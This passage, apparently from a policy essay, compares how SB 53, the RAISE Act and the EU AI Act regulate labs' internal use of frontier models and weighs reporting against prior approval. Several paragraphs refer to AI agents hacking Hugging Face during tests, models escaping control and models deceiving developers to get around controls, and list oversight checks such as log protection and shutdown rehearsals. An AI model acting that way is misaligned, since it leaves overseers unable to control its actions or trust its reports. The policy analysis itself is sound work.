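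The public learns little about internal use from SB 53. A company must publish a report when it "deploys" a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, the company sends a confidential summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" of its own choosing. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered by the main duties.

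A summary filed every three months can easily come after a lab has announced the model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a lab files every 90 days, there is about a 47% chance (42 ÷ 90) that a filing date falls within a 42-day period.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but its definition probably excludes most of the escapes of 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. In September 2026 the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required officials to study a wider definition that would cover the recently reported incidents.

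### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that she thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

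The two laws have nearly the same wording on internal use, including the undefined term "extensively". RAISE also requires registration. As Kwon and Casper read the text in January, before Hochul signed the final amendments, a large developer must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company but not its models, so a registered lab could open several new models to its staff before it next had to file.

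The regulator may eventually fill some of these gaps. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says that a new office within the regulator will have power to make rules. The office could perhaps specify how much internal use is "extensive".

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act does not say explicitly whether its rules for general-purpose models cover internal use. Kwon and Casper think they usually do, based on several provisions:

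1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. The rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market.
3. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says that a model built into a system that is put into service "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. To use a model internally, a lab normally connects it to tools and company systems, and so builds it into such a system.

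This reading is plausible but untested. It relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties. It is also unclear how the reading would apply to a model used only by staff in California.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and applies only to those that sign the Code. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code defines use to include "use of the model by the Signatory". Signatories must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and guard against sabotage by their own models. They must also give regulators a detailed report on a model, including why its remaining risks are acceptable, but this duty is tied to placing the model on the market.

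If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, that report should be due by the time staff start using the model, which would make it the strongest existing duty before internal use. But for models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level framework. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and a lab has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

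| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Model rules since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Before internal use | The company's own review, if use will be extensive | The same, plus registration of the company | Possibly a full model report |
| During internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Updates when a model changes materially |
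| After a serious incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

#### The European inquiries

The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, may soon have to take a position. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, starting as soon as that month, over the hacks their agents had carried out during tests.

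The Next Web reports that some lawyers think a research exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests. The Act has two exemptions that might apply. One covers systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering, for example, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. They think using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

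The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It helps the labs more, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. But a few OpenAI staff were already using the prototype for research. If that use put the prototype into service before the test, the exemption would be harder to claim.

On 2 August, after the July break-in, the Commission gained the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market. Restricting market access would do little about a model that its developer never meant to sell.

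### Models that change and models nobody reports

Kwon and Casper find two gaps besides unclear scope. The laws mostly require checks at fixed points, but an internal model can change every day. Suppose a lab assesses an agent in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the agent may be far more capable, even though the lab judged each change too small to report. European rules require a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides which changes are material.

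Regulators also cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would first need to know which developer to ask, and the bill bans non-compliant deployment only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

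One remedy would be to base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it into sensitive systems. This would target the right models, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. They could more easily verify a numerical limit, such as the total computing power used to run a model, but that would not cover a single agent with write access to training code. Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until its internal practices comply. Regulators can see releases, so this would give them leverage over internal use.

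### What a useful report would contain

The three laws let companies decide most of what goes into a report. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard that would satisfy all three. Their main audience is the evaluation and safety teams that would write the reports, followed by regulators and auditors.

The two main threats their standard covers are AI agents that misbehave on their own initiative and insiders who misuse, steal or tamper with models. For each, the report should discuss means, motive and opportunity. A lab might show an agent's means, for example, by reporting what share of real programming tasks in its own codebase the agent can complete. It could assess motive with tests that give the agent a chance to act against the company while apparently unwatched. The report should also give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

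A model is in scope if it is riskier than anything the company has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If such a model undermines the previous case for safety, the company should send the regulator an updated case within 14 days. A serious and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new case. Otherwise, the company reports every three months, so that many small changes do not go unnoticed.

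With a deadline 14 days after internal use began, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis. Staff would still have had the model for two weeks by then. Even this standard, presented as going beyond the legal minimum, lets the lab decide when use begins. The test is also only whether internal use adds meaningful risk compared with AI that is already public, so it becomes easier to pass whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

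Charnock and colleagues focus on facts that outsiders could compare between companies. Besides safeguards and governance, they want labs to disclose:

- how internal models score on tests of AI research ability, at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner
- what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models
- how long agents usually work without human direction, from seconds to days
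- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are

Some of this could help rivals or pressure them to speed up. A misaligned model could also learn from a description of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish summaries and give the details only to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. The figure on human review seems especially useful. If it fell from 90% to 20% in six months, a regulator would know that the lab was relying much more on its agents, without having to understand how they work.

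### From reporting towards a power to block

The main commitments in Washington are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how a company is organised and do not require it to delay using any particular model. The January standards could require a delay if they include a check before staff get access.

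Amodei's November proposals would take the law further, requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block releases as well as "internal frontier training/deployments if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

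This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which lets staff use a riskier model before the company publishes its analysis. It also seems to go further than the draft law Anthropic was promoting in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a power in the draft to block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

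California may move in the same direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes state recommendations for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for a power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law, and Congress could override them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would replace state AI laws. If the final version covered only public releases, it could end state requirements for labs to report on internal use without replacing them.

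### Reporting compared with prior approval

Reporting can make a lab examine its own risks, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about them. Reporting also gives lawmakers evidence for later rules, though it cannot keep a dangerous model from a lab's staff. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 mainly because it provides this evidence. They argue that rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed, so the state should first collect better evidence. This is the learning-first argument applied to legislation, and it likewise depends on lawmakers acting on what they learn.

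Prior approval could stop a lab from giving an untested agent write access to the code that trains its successor. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in unless it also covered testing. The main drawback is delay. Suppose a lab brings eight new models a year into internal use, and each approval takes 15 days and doesn't overlap with the others. Staff would spend 120 days a year working with an older model. The lab would lose about 11 days of progress a year if each new model made their work 10% faster, and 60 days if each doubled their speed.

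The most serious objection is that regulators don't know enough to decide. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the companies have much of the relevant expertise. Even METR could offer only a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models. An agency that cannot judge the evidence might approve everything, or block models for political reasons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block dangerous deployments but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

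This objection is strong if the regulator has to decide whether a model is secretly misaligned, but much weaker if it only has to check basic controls. An inspector can check that agents cannot edit their own logs, that a shutdown works in rehearsal, and that a test machine cannot reach the internet. The last check would have exposed the fault behind Anthropic's three incidents. California plans to certify independent organisations to do technical reviews, but officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria, so a strict approval rule introduced now would have few qualified reviewers.

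The choice also depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a lab needs approval, it has to wait until it persuades the regulator. If the government can only block use, the lab can use the model until officials show that the risk is unacceptable. To do that, officials have to know about the model in time, and the risk is hard to show when hardly anyone has used it.

As a compromise, the lab could file its assessment before staff get access, then start after a short fixed period unless the regulator objects. Similarly, a company planning an American drug trial submits its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and can usually begin after 30 days if the agency does not stop it. For an internal AI model, the period could be a week, and the regulator could concentrate on basic controls and any alarming test results. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to tell a regulator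 about Mythos Preview by 17 February, seven weeks before it told the public.
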